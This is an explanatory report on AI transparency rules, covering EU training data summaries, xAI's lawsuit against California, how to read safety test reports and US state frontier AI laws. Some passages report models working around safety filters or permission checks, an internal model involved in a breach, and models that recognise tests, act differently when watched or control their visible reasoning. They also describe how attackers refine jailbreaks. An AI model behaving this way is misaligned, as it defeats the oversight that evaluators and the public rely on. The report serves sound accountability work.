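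Some companies, including Mistral, did not name their crawlers. A site owner needs the name to recognise a crawler's visits and block it from collecting more. Most of the template concerns data the provider has already used, but this field helps people control future use of their work.

Some of the wording was also ambiguous. The Lab quotes Anthropic as saying "some data was collected up to" a given date, which does not show when it collected the rest. Microsoft wrote that it "may use" a method to filter illegal content, so a reader cannot tell whether it filtered the data for that model. The section on illegal content in xAI's summary for Grok did not mention removing child sexual abuse material.

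Readers can also have trouble telling which model a summary describes. Google used one document for a broad family of models, even though the Lab considered the differences between them significant. Anthropic and Mistral wrote separate summaries for related models, which often differed in important ways. OpenAI published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol. One document might be enough if Sol is a modified version of Luna, but the public can't easily check whether it is.

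The summaries can be hard to find. The Act requires providers to publish them in the same context as the model, which the Lab takes to mean alongside the model's other documentation. OpenAI put its summaries on a general help page about the AI Act. The researchers found some others by accident after simple searches failed.

### How companies and the AI Office have responded

Blankvoort and colleagues report that Google and OpenAI told Euractiv in January they were working to understand the requirements. Mistral did not reply. Four small developers had filled in the same template by then, so its difficulty is not a convincing explanation for publishing nothing.

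The researchers invited those four to discuss their grades. Only the Swiss AI Initiative had replied by the time they wrote the paper. It accepted the problems they had identified and promised to take them into account next time. But its summary for the later Apertus v1.5 got a B+ for transparency, down from an A for the first version.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, who represents providers in their dealings with the office, describes its earlier approach as very cooperative. The office has since opened a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a channel for companies that build on other firms' models. An illustrator who finds a summary inadequate can now at least report it to the office, which has the power to demand more.

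As part of the August exercise, the European Commission asked more than 30 AI companies how they comply with EU copyright rules, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Commissioner Henna Virkkunen said the Commission had contacted developers that had not published the training data form or had ignored informal questions about copyright, but did not name them. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral did not immediately respond when Euractiv asked whether the Commission had contacted them.

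If a company ignores a formal request, the Commission can send a second one and then fine the company for failing to answer. It can also evaluate a model itself or order a company to take particular measures. In early December, the AI Office was still investigating compliance with the summary duty. Companies do not yet know whether it will treat an unnamed website or an undated dataset as a breach, and its first decisions on this will matter more than the wording of the template.

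### xAI's case against California

xAI, which has since taken the name SpaceXAI, sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on 29 December 2025. The next day it published a short disclosure, which it described as high-level and free of trade secrets. It then asked a federal court for a preliminary injunction, an order that would have stopped California from enforcing AB 2013 against it while the case continued. To obtain one, a company has to show, among other things, that it is likely to win. Judge Jesus Bernal refused on 4 March 2026.

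California argued that xAI had no standing to sue, but the judge disagreed, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026). xAI clearly did not want to disclose more, and the state had declined to rule out enforcement against it. The state's reluctance to say whether xAI's document was sufficient therefore helped the company establish standing.

#### Trade secrets

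xAI argues that California's training data law violates the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution, which forbids the government to take private property without compensation. xAI says in its complaint that facts about its datasets are trade secrets and are "valuable precisely because they are not public" (Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025)). It adds that a trade secret is property, that publication destroys its value, and that California offers no payment for the loss.

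California disputes the first premise, arguing that the law calls only for general descriptions and that xAI has not identified a specific secret it would have to publish. The judge also found xAI's account too abstract. He accepted that a dataset could in theory be a trade secret, but xAI had not alleged that its own datasets were unique or that its cleaning methods were distinctive. It had also acknowledged that many AI companies use overlapping data.

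xAI replied on appeal that even a partial account of its sources could tip off rivals about what to collect. This is plausible for an unusual source. If a company had found that a neglected kind of engineering record greatly improved its model, a single line in a public summary could give the idea away. It is much less plausible for "public internet data", which every competitor already uses. xAI could give a court the details of an unusual source under seal, so the judge was not asking it to destroy its secret in order to protect it.

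Lawmakers can reduce this conflict by letting companies withhold genuine trade secrets. The Institute for Law & AI describes such provisions as a safety valve but accepts that they may undercut transparency. The owners of an unusual data source are likely to be among those most interested in it, along with xAI's rivals.

xAI's own disclosure complicates its claim. If the document satisfies the law, then by xAI's description the law has not cost it any secrets. If it does not, the state must want more than xAI considers "high-level". The takings argument depends heavily on a phrase that the legislature left undefined.

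#### Compelled speech

The First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to suppress it. xAI argues that AB 2013 forces it to speak on a particular subject and discriminates against its viewpoint. It therefore wants the court to apply strict scrutiny, a test few laws survive, under which California would have to show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest.

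The judge agreed with part of this argument. Under a 2025 appeals court ruling, a law that makes a company communicate directly with the public normally faces strict scrutiny. Commercial speech is an exception, and he thought AB 2013 probably fell within it because the summaries give people information about a product they might use or buy.

xAI also claimed that California wanted to single out datasets "riddled with implicit and explicit biases". The judge noted that those words came from a labour federation that had campaigned for the bill. They appear neither in the statute nor in any legislator's statement.

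The judge therefore applied intermediate scrutiny, which requires a law to directly advance a substantial public interest without going further than necessary. xAI argued that no consumer could usefully evaluate a model from information about its training data, which the judge found hard to believe. He had too little evidence to decide whether the law went further than necessary. He found that xAI had shown a "distinct possibility" of winning on free speech, but not a likelihood.

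On appeal, California and its supporters want a more lenient test from *Zauderer*, a 1985 Supreme Court case, which applies when a state requires companies to disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information about a product. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026), filed with a coalition of 28 scholars and civil society groups, compares the training data summaries to the ingredient label on food. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) also favours more lenient review for laws that give people accurate information about products.

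The comparison with an ingredient label fits the kind of speech involved, but a training data summary is less useful than a label. A shopper with a nut allergy can act on the word "peanuts", but a parent who reads that a chatbot was trained on "public internet data" learns almost nothing that distinguishes it from another chatbot. This makes it hard for California to reconcile its claim that the law demands little of companies with its claim that consumers gain much from it. xAI has the opposite difficulty, because it maintains that the same summary would be useless to customers and very valuable to competitors.

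Disclosure could improve safety as well as consumer choice. CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* argues that removing hazardous material from training data is probably the best safeguard against the use of a model for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and that outsiders cannot tell whether a developer has done this without disclosure. AB 2013 requires companies to describe their data cleaning, but a company could meet that requirement with a general sentence about filtering, which outsiders would have no way to check.

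#### Vagueness

A law is unconstitutionally vague if people cannot tell what it requires of them. xAI points out that AB 2013 does not define "dataset" or "data point" and that its list of topics is open-ended. The judge answered that xAI used the word "dataset" throughout its own complaint without apparent trouble, and that an incomplete list can still give fair warning. It remains unclear whether a developer must describe the training data for a system it licensed from another firm, but xAI had not said it used any such system.

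The vagueness claim could have the broadest effect on AB 2013, because xAI's motion challenged the law as vague on its face, meaning for everyone, but made the speech and property arguments only as the law applies to xAI. The company's complaint about the open-ended list is stronger than its complaint about definitions, because a company that has covered each of the twelve topics in a sentence still does not know whether it has complied.

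#### The appeal

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, heard the case on 18 November 2026. It is considering only whether to suspend enforcement temporarily. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. The court had not published a decision by 28 November. The lower court has paused proceedings until the Ninth Circuit rules, and developers still have to comply with AB 2013.

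The appeal matters beyond training data because other laws also require AI companies to publish information. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports concern that a broad ruling for xAI could endanger California's SB 53 and similar safety laws in New York and Illinois. Even intermediate scrutiny would give companies a stronger basis for lawsuits that delay new rules. Two of the groups supporting California told Transformer they expected the state to win. A ruling on trade secrets or vagueness would threaten the other laws less because it would depend more on the details of AB 2013.

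### What copyright lawsuits have revealed

The AI Accountability Lab found in August that none of the summaries mentioned the data sources at issue in current lawsuits over AI training. Reddit, for example, sued Anthropic in 2025 for allegedly scraping its users' comments to train Claude. Anthropic's summary did not name any scraped domains. If Anthropic did crawl Reddit heavily, a proper list of the top 10% of domains would probably include it, because Reddit is a very large site.

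Litigation can also expose conduct that a training data summary would not cover. For example, *Bartz v. Anthropic* revealed that Anthropic had downloaded books it never used for training. The EU template covers only content used for training, so a company could complete it honestly without listing such books.

People suing an AI company can demand internal documents and question its employees under oath. If the answers look incomplete, they can ask a judge to order more. This happened in a case against Meta, where copyright owners wanted to know which magazines the company had used to train its AI. Meta identified nine issues from a 17-year period. The judge told Meta's lawyer that this "seems rather fanciful to me", according to Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful*.

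The judge's doubt shows that a company's account can look incomplete even when a court has required it, though it does not establish that Meta used more than nine issues. This is a reason for caution about summaries that companies write with no opponent to question them. Lawsuits are also a poor substitute for public disclosure because they are slow and expensive, they concentrate on the works of the people suing, and much of the evidence stays confidential. Still, the magazine plaintiffs had a specific number to dispute, while readers of Meta's public summaries have no list of titles to compare with their own.

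## What a useful safety test report contains

A pre-deployment test evaluates a model's abilities, risks or safeguards before its release. A report on such a test can give outsiders more to dispute than a training data summary does, because it usually contains scores. But outsiders can challenge a score only if they know how the tester got it. Wan and colleagues found in 2025 that companies tended to disclose the results of risk tests but often gave too little detail about their methods for outsiders to repeat the tests.

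### From a feared harm to a decision

A full test of a severe risk has six steps, and outsiders need different facts to judge each one.

| Step | What the developer does | What the report has to state |
|---|---|---|
| Name the harm | Describes who might do what with the model | The person's skills and resources, and the scale of the damage |
| Choose a measurable sign | Picks a task that someone causing the harm would need to do | The task, the scoring, and whether the answers could be in the training data |
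| Draw out the model's best performance | Gives it tools, time and several attempts | The exact model version, the tools, the computing budget and the number of attempts |
| Test the safeguards | Has people try to get harmful help from the product | Which safeguards were on, who tried, for how long, and what got through |
| Compare with a threshold | Sets the results against a line it drew earlier | The wording and date of the threshold, and the baseline (such as human experts) |
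| Decide | Releases the model, adds safeguards or holds it back | Who ran the tests, who decided, when, and which evidence counted most |

Leaving out one of these facts can make a result meaningless. A low score on a dangerous task is reassuring only if the tester tried hard to get a high one. A model that fails a task on its first attempt without tools might succeed on its fifth attempt with a web browser.

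### One decision, step by step

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (1 September 2026) covers a single model that the company sells in two forms. Fable is for everyone and has stricter safeguards, while Mythos is for vetted customers.

One of the harms is the development of new chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic's threshold for it, CB-2, applies if a model can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is now the main barrier, so that a well-funded team would no longer need to recruit one of the world's few leading specialists. Anthropic "determined that Mythos 5.1 does not cross the CB-2 threshold." It does treat the model as having reached a lower threshold, CB-1, which covers help with known weapons for people with basic technical training.

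Anyone can check that the threshold came before the decision, because Anthropic keeps dated versions of its safety framework online with the changes marked. The version that applied in September took effect on 8 July. Anthropic had revised the threshold fairly recently. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists the revision among the changes since the previous risk report.

For a measurable sign of the model's ability, Anthropic tested it on a task from the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics. The model received data on RNA sequences, each with a score for an unnamed property. It had to predict the scores of other sequences and design new ones that would score highly. Dyno has given the same task to 57 skilled people since 2018, with a limit of two to three hours. The model made eight attempts, each with up to two hours of tool use, a graphics processor and a million tokens.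 Dyno graded the results.

This test is well reported. The sequences are unpublished, so the model is unlikely to have seen the answers in training. Wan and colleagues found no company that adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its tests, so unpublished material is especially valuable. Anthropic also kept two benchmarks from earlier cards, which were beating three-quarters of the human participants and beating all of them. The model's average performance passed the first benchmark for both prediction and design. One prediction attempt beat the best human, but this did not meet the second benchmark, which is also based on average performance.

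Anthropic considers passing the task "necessary but insufficient" as a sign of danger, so it based its decision more on experts who worked through weapons scenarios with the model. They rated its help from 0 to 4, where 4 means insight comparable to a world-leading specialist. Nobody gave it a 4, and the biologists' median rating was 2. Two of the chemists found the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert, while a third gave it 0, so the rating depends a good deal on the rater. The reviewers' main complaints were that the model rarely had new ideas, planned too optimistically and made mistakes that only an expert would catch.

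Some of the evidence in the card supports the opposite conclusion. In one exercise, five teams, each pairing biology PhDs with AI specialists, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. Two teams had plant disease specialists and three were generalists. The specialist teams scored slightly higher overall, but the graders could not reliably tell the two groups' plans apart, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. The organisers concluded that generalists had largely closed the expertise gap in this scenario, and Anthropic agreed. That conclusion is uncomfortably close to the wording of CB-2. Five teams' written plans are weak evidence about building a weapon, but another company could reasonably have given the exercise more weight.

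### What the card leaves uncertain

The card is inconsistent about which version of the model Anthropic tested. Anthropic first states that all the evaluations in the section used the final version, but two pages later it says that the experts generally used an earlier "helpful-only" version with the safeguards removed. It suspects that the weaknesses that kept the model below CB-2 were somewhat worse in that version. So some of the evidence that the released model is below CB-2 comes from a version that may have been less capable. Anthropic says that this modestly lowers its confidence.

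It is also unclear what result would have led to a different decision. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on the card for the next version, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees that the newer model does not cross the CB-2 threshold but asks what higher number would have crossed it. The newer card includes at least one measure that could be used to set such a number. Graders estimated that people would need 15 working days to reproduce the teams' submissions without the model, up from 8.4 for an earlier model. A developer could announce in advance that, for example, 30 days would count as crossing the threshold.

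Without such a figure, developers tend to judge each new model by comparison with the last. Anthropic judged Mythos 5.1 largely by comparison with Mythos 5. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported that the new model differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and so did not cross CB-2 either. Each comparison may be sound, but several modest gains can add up to a large one, which a chain of comparisons can easily miss.

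Even a numerical threshold leaves room for judgement. On a test of planning covert influence campaigns, Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored within the range Anthropic associates with its second tier of harmful manipulation. The company classified the result as inconclusive because the test had become too easy and the targets were simulated. Both criticisms are fair, but they would be more convincing if Anthropic had made them before it saw the score.

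Anthropic ran most of the tests itself. METR (2026) assessed the model's ability to speed up AI research, but worked mainly from information that Anthropic supplied, including scores on 212 benchmarks. Outsiders can't check some of Anthropic's evidence on that question, because the company redacted many of its internal measures from the public Risk Report.

### Ability, safeguards and tendencies

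The biology tests above are ability tests, which measure what a model can do when someone tries hard to get it to perform. Safeguard tests measure whether people can get harmful help from the finished product. Tendency tests measure what the model does without being asked, such as whether it lies about its work or gets around a restriction to finish a task. The September card includes all three kinds of test.

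| Kind of test | Version to test | Example from the card |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | One without refusals, with good tools | Scores of 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, where Anthropic considers anything above 0.80 notable |
| Safeguards | The product as customers receive it | No evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak (a way around the safeguards) in Fable 5.1 |
| Tendencies | The released model, doing realistic work | Rare cases of working around safety filters or broken permission checks, in under 0.01% of monitored responses |

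Readers can easily draw the wrong conclusion from a result if the report doesn't make clear whether it describes the model alone or the product with its safeguards. Anthropic tested how Opus 5.5 behaves as an agent without the additional safeguards it applies in production, and found that the model refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models compared. Someone who took this as a finding about the product would overestimate the risk. Someone who saw a product refuse a question about viruses could make the opposite mistake and conclude that the underlying model can't answer it.

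The importance of testing safeguards also depends on the results of ability tests. If those tests show that a model cannot do something dangerous, the safeguards against it matter little. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies could not rule out that their new models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons, and released them with additional safeguards. The case for releasing those models then depended on how well the safeguards worked.

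### What a clean result proves

Suppose a tester sends a chatbot 300 harmful requests and it refuses them all. If the chance of failure on each attempt is *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is

(1 − *p*)^300.

The chance of a clean run of 300 attempts is 5% when the true rate, *p*, is about 1%. If the true rate were any higher, that chance would be below 5%, so statisticians call 1% the 95% upper bound. For large numbers of attempts, you can approximate this bound by dividing 3 by the number of attempts.

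The true rate could be far lower, or zero, but the test can't show that. At a million comparable attempts a day, a 1% rate would mean 10,000 failures a day.

| Attempts without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this allows per million attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 31% | About 310,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10 |

The first row applies to ability tests too. A model that failed all eight attempts at a dangerous task might still succeed in almost a third of future attempts. A report therefore has to give the number of attempts, because "the model was unable to do it" means little without that number.

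The attempts also have to be independent. If the 300 requests are really ten requests, each reworded 30 times, the chatbot may refuse all 30 versions for the same reason. In the worst case the tester has learned only as much as from ten attempts, and the upper bound is 26%.

Attackers also break the assumption that future requests will resemble the tested ones. If one wording in 100,000 gets past the safeguards every time, a tester who tries 300 wordings at random has a 99.7% chance of missing it. An attacker uses each refusal to adjust the wording and needs to succeed only once. The attacker can then reuse that wording or post it online, and the safeguards will fail almost every time someone copies it.

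Persistence helps even an unskilled attacker. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, someone who makes 300 independent attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

A refusal rate therefore indicates reasonably well how a product treats ordinary users, but it is a poor guide to how well the product will withstand attack. To help readers judge that, the report needs to include how many people tried to get past the safeguards, how skilled they were, how long they had and what they knew about the safeguards. Anthropic stated that it found no critical-severity jailbreak in Fable 5.1, but the strength of that evidence depends on how much effort went into looking for one.

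### Benchmarks and trials on people

Ability tests have a different weakness because a model's score may not carry over to the people using it. The Virology Capabilities Test has questions about laboratory virology that include images. Experts averaged 0.221 on it, and Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58. This does not necessarily mean that anyone with access to the model has better than expert help in the laboratory.

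In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested that idea in a controlled trial. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to two groups. In one group, 76 people could use the internet but no AI models. The other 77 could use the internet and the leading models of the time from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone in a real laboratory on tasks that modelled the production of a virus from its genetic sequence.

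Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Too few people finished to measure the difference precisely. The 95% confidence interval runs from a success rate with AI about a quarter of the rate without it to one 2.6 times that rate, so the trial doesn't show that the models were useless.

Some results suggested a modest benefit from AI. In growing cells, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group, a gap that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. In an unplanned analysis that pooled the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

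The chat logs partly explain why the models did not help more. The models gave participants usable instructions for growing cells, but often gave them the wrong sequences and materials for the DNA assembly task. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource. A benchmark would miss much of this because the person writing it has already worked out what to ask, and no one has to do the lab work.

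The result is about models from mid-2025 and shouldn't be read as reassurance about the much stronger ones released since. Trials like this are slow. The laboratory work ended in August 2025, and the paper came out the following February. Anthropic says it may skip trials on people for models that don't advance the frontier. Benchmarks will therefore remain the main evidence for many releases, and a report that relies on them should explain why a high or low score would carry over to real use.

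### Hard cases

Even sound test results can go out of date if the developer later changes the product. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 and two months later cut its biology blocks by about 85% because they were stopping too many harmless requests (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). It kept the blocks on virology and toxicology. Changing the filters leaves tests of the model's abilities valid, because the model is the same, but the original safeguard tests no longer describe what customers use. If the developer retrains the model, all the results are in doubt.

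A dated record of changes makes a safety test report more useful. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 opens with a changelog showing that the company corrected several chart labels two days after publication and revised its description of one set of safeguards. Readers can at least tell which version they have. Reports would be more useful still if developers stated in advance which changes to a model would lead them to repeat the tests.

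When a company's staff use a model before its release, it is unclear when deployment began. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that during prerelease testing the model helped the company's engineers complete software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible. A test finished the day before launch is in time for misuse by customers, but it may be weeks late for harm caused by the model's own actions, because the model has already been working on company systems. The Hugging Face breach, too, was mainly the work of an internal model. Anthropic's August Risk Report describes a review before internal deployment and discusses some unreleased models. A report on tendencies should therefore give the date when staff began using the model, as well as the release date.

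Both the test date and the publication date belong in a safety test report, whatever deadlines the law sets. If a developer tests a model before deployment but publishes the report weeks after launch, customers have to decide whether to use the model without seeing the results. A report published on launch day can also be based on old tests. METR (2026) published its evaluation of Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, when the model came out, but the observations dated from 23 September and concerned an early version. Between those dates, METR completed a broader assessment based on much more internal information, and it refers readers to that instead.

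The hardest case is a model that recognises it is being tested. Bengio and colleagues report that this has become more common, and that dangerous abilities could go undetected as a result. A high score on a difficult task is still informative, because a model can't fake an ability it lacks, though it may find a loophole in the scoring. Low scores and good behaviour are less trustworthy, since the model might perform differently when it believes the situation is real. In its August Risk Report, Anthropic says one limitation of its assessment is that its models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

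Testers can check a model's written reasoning for signs that it recognises a test, but Mythos 5.1 was among the best models Anthropic had tested at controlling what that reasoning contains. A report should state how often the model appeared to recognise a test and whether its behaviour changed when it did. It should also compare the test results with what monitors found during real work, where the model has less reason to suspect a test.

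## Safety disclosure rules and how companies have followed them

Until 2026, American AI developers decided for themselves whether and when to publish safety test reports. Leading developers had promised governments that they would publish them, but nobody could fine them for breaking that promise. California made part of the promise legally binding in January 2026, and New York, Illinois and the EU have adopted similar rules.

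### Three sets of voluntary promises

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments to the White House. One was to publish a report on every significant new model, with details of the safety tests they had run and the model's main limitations. This commitment applied only to models more powerful than the best available at the time, and it set no deadline for the report.

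At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including some from China and the United Arab Emirates, promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit in February 2025. Each company would define the level at which a risk became intolerable, and would not develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that level. They also promised to be open about how they were doing this, unless that would increase the risk or give away commercial information out of proportion to the public benefit.

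The G7 countries agreed a code of conduct for AI developers in 2023. Since February 2025, the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has run a questionnaire in which companies describe how they follow the code. Twenty organisations answered in the first round. Their answers describe general processes, such as trying to break their own safeguards, but do not give the results for particular models.

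Anyone can check whether a company's website has a framework, or compare a report's date with the launch date. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found frameworks from 12 companies. Six others had signed the Seoul commitments but had not published a framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. The promise to hold back a dangerous model is much harder to check, because only the company knows all its test results and how close they came to the threshold.

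### Late and missing reports in 2025

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later. It told TechCrunch that the release was experimental and that it would publish the card when the model was generally available. Subscribers were already using the model without the information the card was meant to give them. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul promises. Google replied that it was keeping them and that outside testers, including the UK's AI Security Institute, had examined the model. The accusation is hard to settle because the Seoul text sets no deadline for reporting on a model.

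Meta released its first Llama 4 models in April 2025 with a model card but no technical report. Its report on Llama 3 had run to more than 90 pages. Neither the White House nor the Seoul commitments mention technical reports, so the omission did not clearly break a promise, but it left outsiders with much less detail about how Meta had built and tested the models.

In the same month, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card. A spokesperson said the model would not get one because it was not a frontier model. It was not OpenAI's most capable model, but the White House commitment used the best models of mid-2023 as its baseline, and GPT-4.1 was better than those.

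xAI's case is the clearest. In its framework, the company had committed to sharing evaluation results, yet it released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card and published one about six weeks later. Stelling and colleagues add that a draft of the framework contained specific capability thresholds, and that Grok 4's results on cybersecurity tests exceeded them. xAI left those thresholds out of the final version, which it published in August. That order of events does not prove that the results caused the change, but by the time the framework was final, it no longer contained a line for Grok 4 to cross.

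### How much the frameworks commit companies to

Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI graded the 12 frameworks on what each company had committed to do. They adapted risk management practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power into 65 criteria, in four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. They searched each framework for passages relevant to each criterion and scored it from 0% (not mentioned) to 100% (exemplary). A company that wrote "we will" scored higher than one that wrote "we may consider". One researcher scored the first three groups, another scored governance, and two more reviewed all 780 scores.

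The overall score is the average of the four groups. For Anthropic, which came first, it is

(26% + 21% + 41% + 49%) / 4 ≈ 34%.

Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. The standard is deliberately demanding. A company that adopted the best of the 12 companies' provisions for each criterion would still score only 54%.

The scores for commitments to share test results vary more widely, from 0% to 77%.

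| Developer | Score | What it had committed to |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 77% | Summaries for the public and staff, with disclosure to government bodies and the board |
| OpenAI | 64% | Publishing the factors behind major deployment decisions, and giving staff summaries of test results on request |
| Microsoft | 64% | Publishing information on a model's capabilities and limitations |
| Google DeepMind | 43% | "Aiming" to inform governments if a model reaches a critical level and poses a material public risk |

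None of the 12 committed to letting outside evaluators write their reports without interference, so all of them scored 0% on that criterion.

Anthropic's 77% score measures the commitments in its framework, not the share of test results it published. The researchers read only the frameworks, not system cards, so a company's score could be much higher or lower than its publishing record would suggest. Google DeepMind had not committed to publishing its test results, but it does publish model cards. xAI made a commitment and then launched Grok 4 without keeping it. The scores also do not measure the quality of a promised process, so a company could get credit for defining a threshold even if it had set that threshold far too high.

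The researchers disclose that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third overall. Some of the documents have changed since the researchers graded them, including Anthropic's May 2025 policy, which the company replaced in February 2026.

The scores are still a useful measure of how much there is to enforce. If a company writes that it "may" pause development "as appropriate", nobody can easily show that it broke its commitment. Such wording became more important once California gave the frameworks legal force.

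### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 applies to a developer that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the total includes later fine-tuning as well as the original training run. A common way to estimate the computation is to multiply the number of parameters in use at any one time by the number of training tokens, and then by six. Llama 4 Scout uses 17 billion parameters at a time, and Meta trained it on about 40 trillion tokens:

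6 × (17 × 10^9) × (40 × 10^12) ≈ 4 × 10^24.

Scout's training compute was about a twenty-fifth of SB 53's threshold. The law would not have required Meta to publish anything about the model, even though it was part of the company's flagship release.

Most of the safety duties apply only to large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, counting affiliated companies.

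| Duty | All frontier developers | Large frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | None | Publish it, follow it and review it every year |
| Transparency report at release | Release date, languages, types of output, intended uses, restrictions and contact details | The same, plus summaries of the catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the role of third-party evaluators |
| Risks from internal use | None | Send summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services, by default every three months |
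| Honesty | No materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk | The same, plus none about following the framework |
| Maximum fine | None specified | $1 million per violation |

A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must contribute by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or by escaping its developer's or user's control. A model that gave thousands of people bad medical advice one at a time would fall outside the definition.

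The framework must describe the company's approach to ten topics, including its thresholds, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors and the security of its model weights. California does not prescribe any threshold or test. If a company materially changes its framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. Outsiders can therefore see when a company has weakened a commitment. This was difficult with several of the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues examined, because the companies had not published a record of changes.

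A developer must publish the transparency report before or when it makes a new or substantially modified model available. It can do so in a system card, but a card published three weeks after launch would be late. The rule exempts access given to others mainly to develop or evaluate the model. A company could try to claim this exemption for an "experimental" release, but that would be hard to argue if paying subscribers were using the model for their own work.

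The definition of deployment also excludes a company's own use of a model, so the internal model behind the Hugging Face breach would not have triggered a public report. A large developer must cover internal risks in its framework and in its summaries to the Office of Emergency Services, but those summaries are confidential and exempt from the state's public records law. (SB 53 also has rules on reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers.)

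Companies can redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing the information, and keep the unredacted version for five years. These redactions can be significant, as in Anthropic's Risk Report.

Only the attorney general can sue for the fines. For a company at the $500 million revenue threshold, a $1 million fine is 0.2% of revenue, while the EU's maximum of 3% would be $15 million. For the largest developers, $1 million is a much smaller share. The prospect of a court finding that it broke its own safety promises probably deters a large developer more than the fine does.

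SB 53 was stricter before it passed. According to a California State Assembly analysis, lawmakers dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. They also removed the attorney general's power to change which developers the law covers through regulation. Instead, the Department of Technology makes yearly recommendations to the legislature about which developers to cover.

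### New York, Illinois and the EU

California's approach has spread to New York and Illinois. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the three states' laws, all of which combine transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. In *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California*, Phillips-Robins and Singer (2026) write that New York's RAISE Act differs from California's SB 53 in "minor but meaningful ways", but they consider the similarity more important.

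| | California | New York | Illinois | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with framework and audit duties from January 2028 | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
| Computing threshold | 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^25 |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes | No |
| Who receives the fullest safety report | The public, with redactions | The public, with redactions | The public, with redactions | The AI Office |

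New York can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It is also setting up an office within its financial regulator to oversee developers and review their filings.

Illinois goes furthest in checking compliance. SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, will require leading developers to have an independent audit every year to confirm that they are following their own frameworks. New York's legislature had passed a similar requirement, but the state dropped it after months of negotiation heavily influenced by industry, according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives 1 January 2028 as the start date for the Illinois framework and audit duties. Because auditors will check a company against its own framework, a company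 with a weak one could pass easily.

All three states leave room for a future federal regime. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) explains that developers can meet some state duties by complying with substantially equivalent federal standards. In California, this option covers only incident reporting. Congress has not passed a comprehensive AI law, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* says the federal government has actively opposed state regulation of frontier AI for fear that overregulation will hold back development. CSIS still sees a consensus forming around published safety frameworks, with bills in Michigan and Massachusetts as well.

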